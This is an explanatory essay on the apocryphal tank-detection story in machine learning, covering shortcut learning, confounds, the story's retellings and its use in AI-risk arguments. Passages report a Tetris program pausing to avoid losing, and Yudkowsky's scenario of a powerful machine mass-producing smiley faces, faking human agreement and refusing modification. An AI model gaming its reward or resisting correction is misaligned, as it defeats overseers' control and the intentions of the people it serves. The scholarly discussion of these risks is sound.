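# The neural-network tank-detection story: its origin, its uses and the evidence for its lesson

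## The story and the terms needed to discuss it

The tank story is an anecdote about machine learning in which an army trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find tanks in photographs, and the network learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. Lecturers, textbook writers and journalists have repeated it as a warning since at least the early 1990s. Nobody has found a record of the event as people tell it. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), and Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, searched for a first-hand report without success. But real systems have made similar mistakes. In the tests for *Sky Monitor AI* (2026), a hand-crafted model for judging the night sky above an observatory behaved essentially as a brightness detector, and on one clear but moonlit night it got 37 per cent of the frames right.

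### The standard version

Later writers often quote the version of the story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, from a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In it, the US Army wants to detect camouflaged enemy tanks automatically. Its researchers have 200 photographs, 100 of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They train a network on 50 of each kind until it outputs "yes" for all the tanks and "no" for all the empty forest. Then they run it on the 100 photographs they held back, and it classifies every one correctly. They hand the finished work to the Pentagon, which soon hands it back, complaining that in its own tests the network did no better than chance.

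The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

Yudkowsky added in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal and that he had found no first-hand report. He retold it with the same numbers in his August 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, where he called it a parable that "might or might not be fact". Other versions differ from his on almost every detail. His version is still useful because its numbers are specific enough to work out what the researchers had checked and what they had missed.

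### How a classifier learns, and what the second hundred photographs were for

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A neural-network classifier receives a digital photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, so a black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side supplies 65,536 numbers. The network multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the products, and it may repeat the process on the results several times. The final output is a single number, which counts as "tank" if it is above some threshold and "no tank" if it is below. Nobody writes a description of a tank into the program, and its answers are arbitrary before training because the weights are still arbitrary.

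Training needs labelled examples, which here are photographs that a person has marked with the right answer. The computer runs a few of them through the network and measures the error by comparing the outputs with the labels. It calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. According to Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton's 2015 review *Deep learning*, this cycle repeats over many small sets of examples until the average of the objective function, the measure of error, stops decreasing. The procedure only brings the outputs into line with the labels, so the network can end up using any property of the pictures that achieves this.

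A network with enough weights may classify its training photos correctly by, in effect, memorising them: photo 1 yes, photo 2 no, photo 3 no, and so on through what Yudkowsky called one hundred special cases. Such a network could only guess at photo 101, so the researchers in the story kept half of their pictures back for a held-out test. A held-out test uses examples that the designers took from the same collection as the training data but kept out of training. A network that had only memorised would get about 50 of the 100 held-out photos right. The chance of getting all 100 right by tossing a coin is one in 2<sup>100</sup>, or roughly one in 10<sup>30</sup>.

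The researchers were right to conclude from their perfect score that the network had learned some general property that separates the two piles of photographs, rather than memorising individual photographs. But the score did not show which property the network had learned.

### Tanks, weather and the two missing piles

The *intended criterion* is the property the designers want the system to respond to, here the presence of a tank. The *learned criterion* is the property the trained system actually responds to, here the weather. Nothing in a picture marks either criterion as the right one, and the army's network would have been a success for someone who wanted a cloud detector. Yudkowsky notes that a picture with 65,536 pixels has no 65,537th pixel marking it as a positive example. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, likewise describe the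 intended solution as dependent on the observer.

A *confound* is a property that varies together with the intended criterion in the data, as clouds do with tanks in the story. In the study of causes, a confounder is a common cause of two other things. In the story, that would be the photographers' timetable, which determined both whether a tank stood among the trees and what the sky looked like. But machine-learning researchers often use the word for the misleading feature itself. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), for example, the confounder matches its usual class in 98 per cent of the examples and departs from that pattern in the other 2 per cent. David Steinmann and colleagues, in their survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), would prefer to keep the word for its causal sense.

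The researchers in the story did not have even that 2 per cent. Two kinds of subject and two kinds of weather make four possible kinds of photograph, and they had only two.

| Kind of photograph | Number among the 200 | Right answer | Answer from the weather alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy day | 100 | tank | tank |
| Tank, sunny day | 0 | tank | no tank |
| Empty forest, cloudy day | 0 | no tank | tank |
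| Empty forest, sunny day | 100 | no tank | no tank |

A tank detector and a cloud detector give different answers only for the kinds of photographs in the two middle rows, and the collection contains none of these. Setting half of the collection aside for a test therefore cannot show which detector the network has learned.

The Pentagon's result follows from the same table. Suppose that half of its photographs showed tanks, and that the weather was unrelated to whether a photograph showed a tank. If a fraction *c* of all the photographs had cloudy skies, a cloud detector would be right about the cloudy tanks, which make up *c*/2 of the total, and about the sunny forest, which makes up (1 − *c*)/2. These add up to one half for any value of *c*. If all the photographs had been taken on one overcast day, for example, the network would have answered "tank" every time, which would be right for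 every photograph of a tank and wrong for every photograph of empty forest.

A *shortcut* is a learned criterion that works on the training data and on similar tests but fails where the intended criterion would still work. In the tank story, the shortcut is cloudiness. Relying on a shortcut is also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was watching the questioners' faces. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which people collected the data and those in which they use the system. It can be very slight. If the Pentagon had taken new photographs of the same tanks in the same woods with the same camera, changing which subject it photographed on cloudy days would have been enough. The shift only reveals the network's fault, since a network that had learned to recognise tanks would still have worked.

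### Three faults that retellings confuse

People tell the tank story to illustrate several different faults, and some of them don't notice the difference. Branwen points out that in some versions the network fails as soon as the researchers test it on photographs they had held back. That would be a different fault from the one in Yudkowsky's version and would need a different remedy.

*Overfitting* means fitting the peculiarities of individual training examples, with memorisation as the extreme case. An overfitted network scores high on the training photographs and much lower on the held-out photographs. A held-out test is meant to detect this, and in the standard version of the story the network passes it.

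*Dataset bias* is a systematic difference between a dataset and the world it is meant to represent. A model trained on a biased dataset scores well on both the training and the held-out photographs, but worse on photographs that somebody else collected independently. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, complained that some well-known image collections, begun as attempts to represent the visual world, had "become closed worlds unto themselves". The army's 200 photographs are a small example, because in them tanks coincide with cloudy skies.

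A program can also learn a shortcut from a well-collected dataset. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations created by sampling from correlations that exist in the world. Their example is a program that tells waterbirds from landbirds. If only the waterbird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature, that correlation comes from sampling. But waterbirds do spend more time near water, so even a perfectly representative collection would let the program use the background and ignore the bird. The confound in the tank story comes from sampling, and its researchers could have removed it by also taking photographs with the tanks on a sunny day and without them on a cloudy one.

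A *wrongly specified objective* is a fault in what training rewards. Suppose the army had scored its network only on the share of tanks found, with no penalty for false alarms. A network that answered "tank" to every photograph would then earn full marks. Under such an objective, behaviour that the designers do not want scores highly on any set of photographs. More or better data would not help, which is one reason Branwen considers these faults more troubling than dataset bias. The objective in the story is sound, because every label is correct and a network that really detected tanks would also have scored perfectly.

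Researchers draw the boundary of shortcut learning in different places. Geirhos and colleagues include reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its reward, and mention a Tetris program that learned to pause the game to avoid losing. The two are similar in that a system does well by a measure without doing what was intended. But the Tetris program's trick does not depend on an accident of its training examples. Pausing prevents a loss in every game of Tetris, whereas using clouds to detect tanks fails when a tank is photographed in the sun.

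### Three lessons

The *data lesson* is that high accuracy on a held-out test does not show that a system has learned the intended criterion. Royston Goodacre and colleagues drew this lesson in a 1994 tutorial for chemists, which Branwen quotes, writing that training and test sets should contain representative examples covering all the properties that matter for the problem. The lesson concerns data collection and testing, and it would apply equally to statistical methods that don't use neural networks.

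The *opacity lesson* is that people cannot tell what a trained network has learned by examining it. In Fraser's (1998) version, the Pentagon's results baffle everyone for a long time because nobody understands how the network has trained itself, until somebody solves the puzzle by looking at the photographs. Fraser's moral is that a network of more than a few dozen neurons is virtually impossible to analyse.

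If an instrument could display the property that any given network responds to, the opacity lesson would be false, but the data lesson would still hold. Getting 100 answers right out of 100 would still not show whether the network detected tanks or clouds, though the instrument would.

The *goal lesson* is that a system that behaves as wanted in training may have learned to pursue something else. Yudkowsky used the story to make this point in the Bostrom and Cirkovic volume. He was criticising a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train simple machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then use what they had learned to reward more powerful machines. Yudkowsky replied that a network trained on smiling faces might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. While the machine was weak, it could obtain smiles only by doing what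 people wanted, so it would appear to work, but a much more powerful machine could manufacture the tiny pictures in enormous numbers.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Whether or not that objection is right, the goal lesson does require more assumptions than the other two. The army's network sorts photographs and pursues no goal. Extending its mistake to a machine with the wrong goal means assuming that a learned criterion can come to steer what a system does. It also means assuming that the system stays competent when conditions change, whereas the tank network did no better than chance.

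## What the story has been used to argue

The first writers known to have printed the tank story were criticizing the neural networks of their day, not the future machines that Yudkowsky and Hibbard were arguing about.

### Whether networks generalise as people do

In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus (1992) asked what a network would need to extend its training to new cases as a person would. Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher at Berkeley and a long-standing critic of AI research. The brothers began with "continue this sequence" questions in intelligence tests, which always have more than one right answer. After 2, 4, 8, for example, someone who doubles each number will write 16, while someone who adds two, then four, then six will write 14. Most people agree on an answer only because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable.

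A network may lack people's sense of appropriate generalisation. When it gives an unexpected answer, the Dreyfuses argued, one could equally well say that it had been using a different definition all along and that the answer had only now revealed the difference. Their example was the tank network, which they called a legend. It had generalised perfectly well, from woods with shadows to other woods with shadows. They concluded that a network must share the human brain's size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization to share that sense. They also recommended that a network's training progress as a human learner does, from rules and facts to responses to whole situations.

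The story supports the Dreyfuses' premise that a network can learn something other than what its makers intended. It gives much less support to their conclusion that only a brain-like network would avoid this. The army could have got a working tank detector by photographing tanks in both kinds of weather, without making the network any more like a brain. The Dreyfuses could reply that somebody with human common sense would first have to think of the weather, and that the next set of photographs would contain some other coincidental difference. That is a fair reply, but its strength depends on how common such coincidences are, which one anecdote can't show.

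Blay Whitby drew a more practical conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence: A Beginner's Guide* (2012), in a passage that Branwen quotes in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Whitby says that the great advantage of networks is that they find their own criteria for sorting things, but that the criterion a network finds may not be the one its makers want. He concludes that training needs a manageable, well-defined problem, and that it is unclear how a network could learn to deal with "the world". In his version of the story, the older researchers first suspect that something has gone wrong when the network correctly answers "tank" for a picture in which a sand dune completely hides the tank.

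That detail shows that a right answer can be a warning when a system had no legitimate way of reaching it. But the example does not support Whitby's conclusion well. The army's problem was already small and well defined, since the system only had to detect whether a tank was present on a single firing range. With a larger and more varied collection of photographs, an accidental difference in the photography would have been less likely to match the presence of tanks.

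The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles was less sure that the network's independence was a defect. Her 2006 essay "Computing the Human" discussed a proposal for sensors that could evolve independently of their designers' categories. She thought such devices might enrich human perception by revealing new ways to divide up the world, or might divide it in ways radically different from those of the people who train them. She compared the tank story with another that she also thought might be apocryphal, in which people had picked up a machine's categories. American soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War had trained on simulators in which flames shot out of a destroyed tank. Real Iraqi tanks did not do this, and the soldiers fired four to five times as much ammunition as they needed to at some of them.

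The tank network is a rather weak example of an alien way of seeing. People easily tell cloudy days from sunny ones, and in every version of the story a person works out what the network was doing. The researchers already knew the distinction the network used but had not thought to apply it to their own photographs.

Dennis Polis applied the story to the philosophy of mind in *God, Science and Mind* (2012). He took it as evidence that the training of networks is mindless, because the system did not know the purpose of the exercise. A network that had learned to detect tanks would not have known the purpose either, so the mistake about the weather adds nothing to his argument.

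### The argument from opacity

Fraser used the story in 1998 to argue that people should be slow to trust neural networks. In his essay, the Pentagon wants to fit each of its tanks with a camera and a computer that will warn the crew of threats. Fraser argues that if people cannot analyse a trained network, they cannot tell whether it has memorised its inputs or is "cheating" in some other way. He concludes that investors are right to be wary of a network that predicts share prices, however good its first results.

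Half of this conflicts with Fraser's plot, in which a held-out test rules out memorisation. His scientists can't tell at first which general property the network has learned, but they eventually find out by looking at the photographs, without analysing any neurons. The story's only support for the claim that analysis is impossible is the long period in which everyone is baffled, which is evidence only if it happened.

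The argument soon reached students through Linda Null and Julia Lobur's textbook *The Essentials of Computer Organization and Architecture*, first published in 2003. The book says people cannot understand a network of more than 10 to 20 neurons, a lower limit than Fraser's few dozen. It also presents the story as a real US military project, according to the passage in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.

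### From tanks to human happiness

Yudkowsky's argument has more steps than any of these, and the story supports some of them much better than others. In the 2008 chapter he classed the tank network as a "technical failure", in which a program runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmers think it does. He classed Hibbard's proposal for machines that value human happiness the same way.

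The first step is a counting argument from *Magical Categories*. If pictures have only three pixels, each black or white, there are 2<sup>3</sup>, or 8, possible pictures. Each can go into either of two piles, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, ways to sort them. If somebody labels five of the pictures, the other three can still go into either pile, so 8 ways of sorting fit the labels perfectly. The pictures in Yudkowsky's example have 65,536 black-and-white pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible pictures, and the number of ways to sort them is two raised to the power of that number. No feasible number of labels would leave only one way of sorting, so how a learner sorts new pictures depends on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others.

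The second step applies the same reasoning to smiles. Yudkowsky imagines a training set of three smiles labelled positive and eight pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. The machine is later given things that were not in the training set, including galaxies and molecule-sized smiley faces. A rule that counts the tiny faces as smiles and a rule that excludes them both fit all eleven labels.

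A smile recogniser trained on labelled pictures is the same kind of program as the tank network, so the same count applies directly to it. But the count shows only that a wrong rule is available, not whether a given learner would settle on it, which depends on the learner's inductive bias.

Yudkowsky expects trouble because the boundary of a concept like "smile" depends on what people want it for. Hibbard would exclude the molecular faces because he does not want his machine to make them, whereas somebody sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. Labels do not reflect considerations that never came up when people were labelling the examples. For example, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether to switch off a brain-damaged patient's life support, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support.

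The analogy comes in at the third step. Hibbard had proposed building what the recogniser learned into a more powerful machine as its values. Nothing in the tank story corresponds to this, because the army's network only classified photographs and did nothing to bring about cloudy skies. A true parallel would need a second machine, such as a robot photographer that the army rewards whenever the network labels its photograph "tank" and that learns to go out only under heavy cloud. The story has no such robot, so it can't show whether one would learn its job well or keep doing it when conditions changed.

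The fourth step concerns what changes between training and use. In the story, the Pentagon takes new photographs, while in Yudkowsky's scenario the machine becomes powerful enough to manufacture smiles instead of earning them. Both are distribution shifts, but the second is more worrying because the Pentagon found its network's mistake by chance, whereas a machine that searches for whatever scores highest with a recogniser is likely to seek out the recogniser's mistakes.

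The last step in the argument is that nobody can correct the error. Yudkowsky's chapter assumes that people could not modify a machine of superhuman intelligence without its consent. In an e-mail to Hibbard headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the programmers' frantic frowns would by then count for little against a vast number of tiny smiling faces. This too is an assumption about powerful machines, and it has no counterpart in the story, where the Pentagon handed its network back.

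*Magical Categories* also makes an argument that does not depend on the tank story. Even if Hibbard's recogniser agreed with him about every human face, Yudkowsky thought, a powerful enough machine would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. The machine would have learned exactly the intended criterion, and the mistake would be the choice of smiles as the objective. Better training photographs would therefore not help, although they would fix the tank network.

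### Hibbard's objections

Hibbard read a draft of the chapter in June 2006 and argued about it with Yudkowsky by e-mail. Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky was relying on examples that "fail trivially" and was not demonstrating a general problem. He argued that the army's primitive network had failed because it lacked intelligence. He thought it contradictory to suppose that a machine intelligent enough to remake the galaxy could not tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

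Yudkowsky replied that a network the size of a galaxy would have given the same result as the army's. In a second e-mail, he distinguished two abilities that he thought Hibbard had confused. Telling two pictures apart is easy, since a computer need only compare their pixels. Sorting pictures the way somebody wants is a different ability, because the pictures don't show how that person wants them sorted. He asked Hibbard to imagine people who wanted a weather detector, used the same photographs and labels with a slightly different learning algorithm, and were dismayed to find that the network had made what they would consider the stupid mistake of learning to detect tanks.

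This answers the charge of contradiction, but it also undermines the claim about the galaxy-sized network. If a slightly different algorithm could learn to recognize tanks from those photographs, a vastly larger network might too. A larger network guarantees neither success nor failure, which counts equally against Hibbard's confidence and Yudkowsky's prediction.

Hibbard's forecast about recognition has held up well. Current language models readily answer that a galaxy full of microscopic smiley faces would not be a happy one. But Yudkowsky had already granted that a superintelligence could tell such faces from smiling human ones. His argument was about what training would lead it to pursue.

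By the time of the exchange, Hibbard had dropped the idea of fixed, built-in recognition. In a 2004 paper he proposed that machines should go on learning what happiness is, reinforced by people's agreement. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, since a machine might learn to produce mere imitations of agreement, just as it might of smiles.

Yudkowsky's version of the story reappeared in a chapter of the 2013 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. Later writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, has also used the story more constructively. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on the subject, introduces the tank classifier as an "old fable" and uses it to pose a research problem. A person who looked through the labelled photographs might notice that they fit several ideas and ask which one was meant. The problem is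 whether a learning program could do the same.

The usual method, in which a program asks its user to label borderline cases, would not be enough. In Arbital's version, the tanks stand in sunshine, and the program probably learns brightness first because it is a very simple concept. It then shows the user random patterns of pixels of middling brightness. The user, who does not understand what is happening, answers "not tanks" every time, and the program learns to classify only quite bright pictures as tanks. To ask a useful question, it would have to detect that a second concept, the presence of a tank, also fits the examples. The entry uses the story to specify a task, so an invented case works as well as a real one.

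### Lecturers and journalists

Teachers have mostly used the story to teach the data lesson, often presenting it as fact. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gives several examples. In *Cellular Automata* (2001), Andrew Ilachinski writes that the army made the mistake "recently" and concludes that how well a network learns depends almost entirely on its database. A 2002 computer-science lecture at Rice University moved the events to Operation Desert Storm and put the network in control of unmanned tanks, which did nothing on sunny days and fired heavily on cloudy ones. Gordon Rugg's *Using Statistics* (2007) instead introduces the story as probably an urban legend.

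The same split continued online and in papers. *The Future of Neural Networks* (2012) cites the Pentagon's experience, without expressing doubt, as an example of the costly mistakes that overconfidence in networks can cause. A blog post, *What exactly do Artificial Neural Networks learn?* (2014), calls the story "probably apocryphal" but still a perfect illustration.

The press has used the story to argue about particular projects. Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* looked at why American defence agencies had turned away from neural networks after spending heavily on them in the 1990s. One Air Force researcher still worked on them but avoided the term when discussing funding. According to the article, sceptics kept money away from the field by pointing to its failures. The next thing it described was the tank story, which almost everyone in the field had heard and which "might be apocryphal".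 The article thus includes a failure that nobody could document among the reasons for distrust, though it does not establish that the story lost anyone a grant.

The best-known newspaper telling is Heather Murphy's *New York Times* article of October 2017, which Branwen quotes. Two Stanford researchers, Kosinski and Wang, had trained a program to judge people's sexual orientation from facial photographs, and they believed it was responding to grooming and to fixed features such as nose shape. Tomaso Poggio, who directed a research centre on minds and machines at MIT, told the tank story to show how such a belief could be wrong. In his version, the Army's program separates American from Russian tanks with 100 per cent accuracy but turns out to be measuring brightness.

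The parable gave readers a reason to ask what else might differ between the two groups of photographs, but no evidence that anything did. Another researcher in the article, Dr Cox, made the more useful observation that gay people in his own studies of dating profiles tended to post higher-quality photos, which is a specific confound that could be measured. Kosinski replied that he and Wang had gone to great lengths to keep such factors from influencing their results.

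### Whether to tell it at all

Fraser conceded that the story might be apocryphal but wrote that "it doesn't really matter", since it illustrated the problem perfectly. Most tellers who admit a doubt seem to agree, because they tell the story anyway.

Branwen thinks they should stop, partly on the grounds that discussion of AI risk already relies too much on fiction such as *The Terminator*. There is some sign that the legend has entered the factual record. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures of AI systems, has an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", with *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* filed under it as a report. Anyone who counted the database's incidents without reading them would therefore include the legend.

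Branwen also argues, correctly, that nobody can learn from a fable how common or how serious dataset bias is. In *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader quoted Yudkowsky's parable and asked whether this kind of problem had ever caused serious damage. People replied with examples such as a face-tracking camera that had been called racist and important e-mails lost to spam filters. A single true story would not have shown how common such problems are either, because that requires a survey of many systems.

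The point about toolmakers is stronger. People who build methods for detecting shortcuts need a faulty network to test them on, and Branwen notes that stories about Russian tanks don't help the developers of LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's decisions. LIME's developers instead deliberately trained a bad classifier, which told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. That example was artificial too, but other researchers could run it.

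Finally, Branwen fears that the story encourages complacency by making neural networks look like toys whose failures are amusing and easy to diagnose. Modern networks are powerful and widely deployed, and some of their failures are serious and hard to diagnose. For instance, somebody can craft an input, called an adversarial example, to defeat a network that works flawlessly in normal use. Branwen offers no evidence of how listeners react to the story, and the effect probably depends on the moral that comes with it. The article on defence funding fits the worry quite well, but Yudkowsky used the story in an argument that AI could destroy the world, which seems unlikely to make readers complacent.

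Knowing the story may not stop researchers from making the same mistake. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whom Branwen quotes, knew the story but still made the mistake in a project on recognising insects. He called it "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

How much the story's truth matters depends on what the teller wants to prove. Yudkowsky's count of possible rules, Whitby's warning that a network may find an unwanted criterion and the Dreyfuses' point about rival definitions are all claims about what *can* happen, and an imaginary network illustrates them as well as a real one. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he wanted the example only for this kind of illustration. Some tellers go further and claim that only a brain-like network would do better, or that a powerful machine would pursue the wrong goal. Those claims would not follow from the story even if it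 were fully documented.

Fraser's argument depends more than he admits on the event having happened. He claims that real engineers can't work out what a real network has learned, and a fictional failure is no evidence for that. Anyone who cites the Pentagon's wasted money as a reason for caution has the same problem. These tellers need a documented case, and there is one that involves military vehicles. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reproduces, with a modern network, the finding that programs for recognising vehicles in a standard set of radar images rely heavily on the ground around the vehicles.

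## How the published versions differ

The army's network can be cited as a real failure only if it existed, and the retellings are the first place to look for evidence that it did. Jeff Kaufman and Gwern Branwen both collected dated versions of the story, traced each one back through its sources, and noted where the chain stopped. A commenter on LessWrong had suggested that the original study might be a report on data collected at Fort Carson in November 1993, but that is too late, because Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks* that a version of the story was already in print in 1992.

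Branwen searched Google Books, Google Scholar, online forums and Twitter. In the years before, several people had found only secondary sources citing one another. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, tellers who cite a source always cite a fairly recent one, such as Hubert Dreyfus, and the chain of citations ends there. This is slightly overstated, because a 1994 tutorial cites a television programme, though Branwen does not identify the episode. Another document cites a 1996 textbook, Skapura and Gordon's *Building Neural Networks*, but readers who searched the book found only an ordinary passage about recognising tanks in radar images.

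Branwen contrasts this with another popular AI story, which can be traced to a document. In that story, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop claimed that one graduate student could solve computer vision in a summer. The 1955 proposal for the workshop suggested that ten carefully selected scientists, working for two months, could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems.

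### The first versions, 1991 to 1998

The earliest dated version that Branwen found is from television, about 34 minutes into "The Thinking Machine", the fourth episode of a series on the history of computers. In Britain the series was called *The Dream Machine*, and a museum catalogue entry, ACMI's *The Thinking machine*, lists the episode under that title. Branwen dates the broadcast to 8 November 1991, which is probably a slip for 8 December, the date in Watchmode's online listing, *The Machine That Changed the World*. According to LEO Computers, a website about an early British computer, BBC 2 showed the series on Sunday evenings in November and December, which fits 8 December 1991, a Sunday, but not 8 November, a Friday.

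Hubert Dreyfus was interviewed for the episode, and Branwen infers that Dreyfus was telling the story by 1990 or 1991. The story does not appear in the 1972 edition of Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do*.

Two printed versions followed in 1992. Dreyfus and Dreyfus introduced the story in their article as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is another name for research on neural networks). In the revised edition of his book, Dreyfus (1992) told it in very similar words but left out "the legend of", as Kaufman noticed. Since both came out in the same year, Dreyfus may have dropped the phrase from the book, or the brothers may have added it to the article. A reader who saw only the book would have taken the story for history. The book has numbered notes for a text-reading network on the page before the story and for a tale by Borges on the page after,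 but none for the army's experiment. It also adds that the army took the pictures with tanks "on a later day", which helps to explain why the weather was different.

In their 1994 tutorial for chemists, Royston Goodacre and colleagues say that the BBC's science series *Horizon* had discussed the case "some time ago". The tanks are in sunshine in their version, as in Dreyfus's. *The Dream Machine* was also a BBC programme, so they may have misremembered the title, in which case their version and Dreyfus's are not independent. A book on data analysis published in 2000 repeated the tutorial's version almost word for word.

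In September 1994, less than three years after the broadcast, Fernando Pereira of AT&T Bell Laboratories told the story in the RISKS Digest, an e-mail forum on the dangers of computers. Its readers were discussing whether a bank could hide unlawful discrimination inside a neural network. In Pereira's version, a US defence contractor reports excellent results, but the network does no better than chance on new images from the client. The tank pictures turn out to have a very different average brightness from the others, in both the training and the test sets. Pereira does not mention the weather. He called the story "possibly apocryphal" and asked whether anyone knew if it had really happened or was just "urban folklore".

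Fraser's version, published in 1998, is the earliest dated version in Branwen's collection that gives the number of photographs. It also includes a vault for the held-out half, a mainframe computer and the Pentagon's suspicion.

Two people have since recalled hearing the story before any of these versions were published. Chris Brew said in 2017 that he had heard it in 1984 "with pigeons instead of neural nets", and an anonymous reader told Branwen that a lecturer had used it on a master's course in 1990. Memories from decades ago are weaker evidence than print, but the Dreyfuses called the story a "legend", which also implies that it was already circulating.

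### What the tellers disagree about

The table compares eight versions. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes the last five, including one that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research at MIT, told in a video. Only Fraser's version gives a number of photographs, which is 200.

| Version | Supposed date | What the network had to tell apart | What it learned instead | How the fault came to light |
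|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Early days of the perceptron | Woods with and without partly hidden tanks | Sun with tanks, cloud without | It failed on new pictures of the same woods |
| Pereira, RISKS Digest, 1994 | Not given | Scenes with and without tanks | Average brightness | It failed on the client's images |
| Fraser, 1998 | 1980s | Trees with and without tanks behind them | Cloud with tanks, sun without | It failed on the Pentagon's new photographs |
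| Rice University lecture, 2002 | Operation Desert Storm | Friendly and enemy tanks | Flattering pictures under blue skies, fuzzy spy photographs | Unmanned tanks shot at everything or at nothing |
| Hayles, 2006 | Not given | Real tanks and plywood cutouts | Clouds | It failed when both kinds stood in the same landscape |
| Rugg, 2007 | Not given | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sunshine, winter gloom on the steppes | It failed in a demonstration for the military |
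| Minsky, 2011 | Not given | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | A difference in how two rolls of film were developed | The researchers found out a few hours later |
| Whitby, 2012 | Not given | A firing range with and without tanks | The angle of the shadows, morning or afternoon | It answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank |

The versions differ on where the camera was. Most seem to place it on the ground, but the USS Clueless blog post *Stardate 20011113.1448* (2001) describes aerial reconnaissance photographs, and Alexander Harrowell's 2017 version describes a satellite that could detect Soviet tanks only under a clear sky.

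The weather is the most useful detail for working out who copied whom. It doesn't affect the moral, so a teller has no reason to change it deliberately and little reason to check it. Of the pre-1998 versions that Branwen quotes, four mention the weather, and all four put the tanks in sunshine: the two by Dreyfus, the chemists' tutorial and a 1997 book by Vasant Dhar and Roger Stein. Fraser puts them under cloud, as do Ilachinski in 2001, Null and Lobur in 2003, Yudkowsky in 2008 and Polis in 2012, though a few later versions still have sunshine. The weather also switched in the versions with two kinds of tank. A programming tutorial from 2000 has Soviet tanks in bright sun and American ones under cloud, whereas Rugg, and later Poggio in the *New York Times*, have the opposite.

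Some of the later versions also share wording. In Fraser's version, the military ends up as the "proud owner" of a multi-million-dollar computer that can tell whether it is sunny. In Null and Lobur's, the government is the "proud owner" of a very expensive network that can do the same. Both versions also have the same numbers of photographs as Yudkowsky's. The other two probably derive from Fraser's version or a source he used, so the agreement among the three is little evidence that the numbers are right.

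Yudkowsky's much-quoted version agrees with Fraser's about the weather and contradicts Dreyfus's. This is some evidence against Branwen's view that Dreyfus's version became the standard text and that diligent writers correct other versions against it.

Other versions are unclear about which photographs the network failed on. In Polis's and Ilachinski's versions, the network fails immediately on photographs it was not trained on. An overfitted network behaves this way, but both writers blame the weather. Their explanation works only if tanks and clouds did not go together in the new photographs, which neither writer says. A 2003 technical report by David Gerhard says that the tanks and the clouds coincided "in the test data", where the coincidence would have helped the network. Gerhard presumably meant the training data.

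Mistakes like these suggest that the tellers were retelling the story from memory of its moral. Someone who had been there, or who had a report of the experiment, would be much less likely to misstate which photographs revealed the fault.

### How far the variation counts against the story

Branwen concludes that the story is an urban legend and lists the features it shares with other urban legends. It is funny, has a moral and appeals to an old distrust of neural networks, and involving the US military gives it authority. Most people seem to hear it in a class or at a conference. These features explain why people repeat the story, but they would also explain why people repeat a true one, so they are poor evidence about whether it happened.

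The contradictions are better evidence, at least about the details. The same tanks can't have been both in sunshine and under cloud, and the researchers can't have discovered the mistake both within hours and in front of an audience of officers. At most one account of each detail is right, so tellers must have invented or misremembered the rest. But people also garble real events, as they did with the Dartmouth tale, which is badly distorted but has a real proposal behind it.

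An even closer comparison is the wolf-and-dog classifier that LIME's developers deliberately trained badly for a 2016 paper. In June 2017 Evgeniy Nikolaychuk described it as a network that had "learned incorrectly", without mentioning that this was intentional. If the original paper had disappeared, anyone comparing later versions might have concluded that the network was a myth, when only the accident was untrue.

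The order in which the details appear is more damaging to the tank story. The published versions gain details over time, whereas retellings of a real event might be expected to lose details such as the year or the name of a laboratory. The 1992 versions do not specify the army or the wood, and mention only "a number of pictures". By 1998 the story includes 200 photographs and a vault, and by 2007 it also mentions Arizona. Unless Fraser and Rugg had separate sources that they did not mention, somebody made these details up. But the published versions can't show how the story began. If the event happened around 1960, in the early days of the perceptron, some thirty years passed before the first known broadcast, and people may have told more exact versions in that time.

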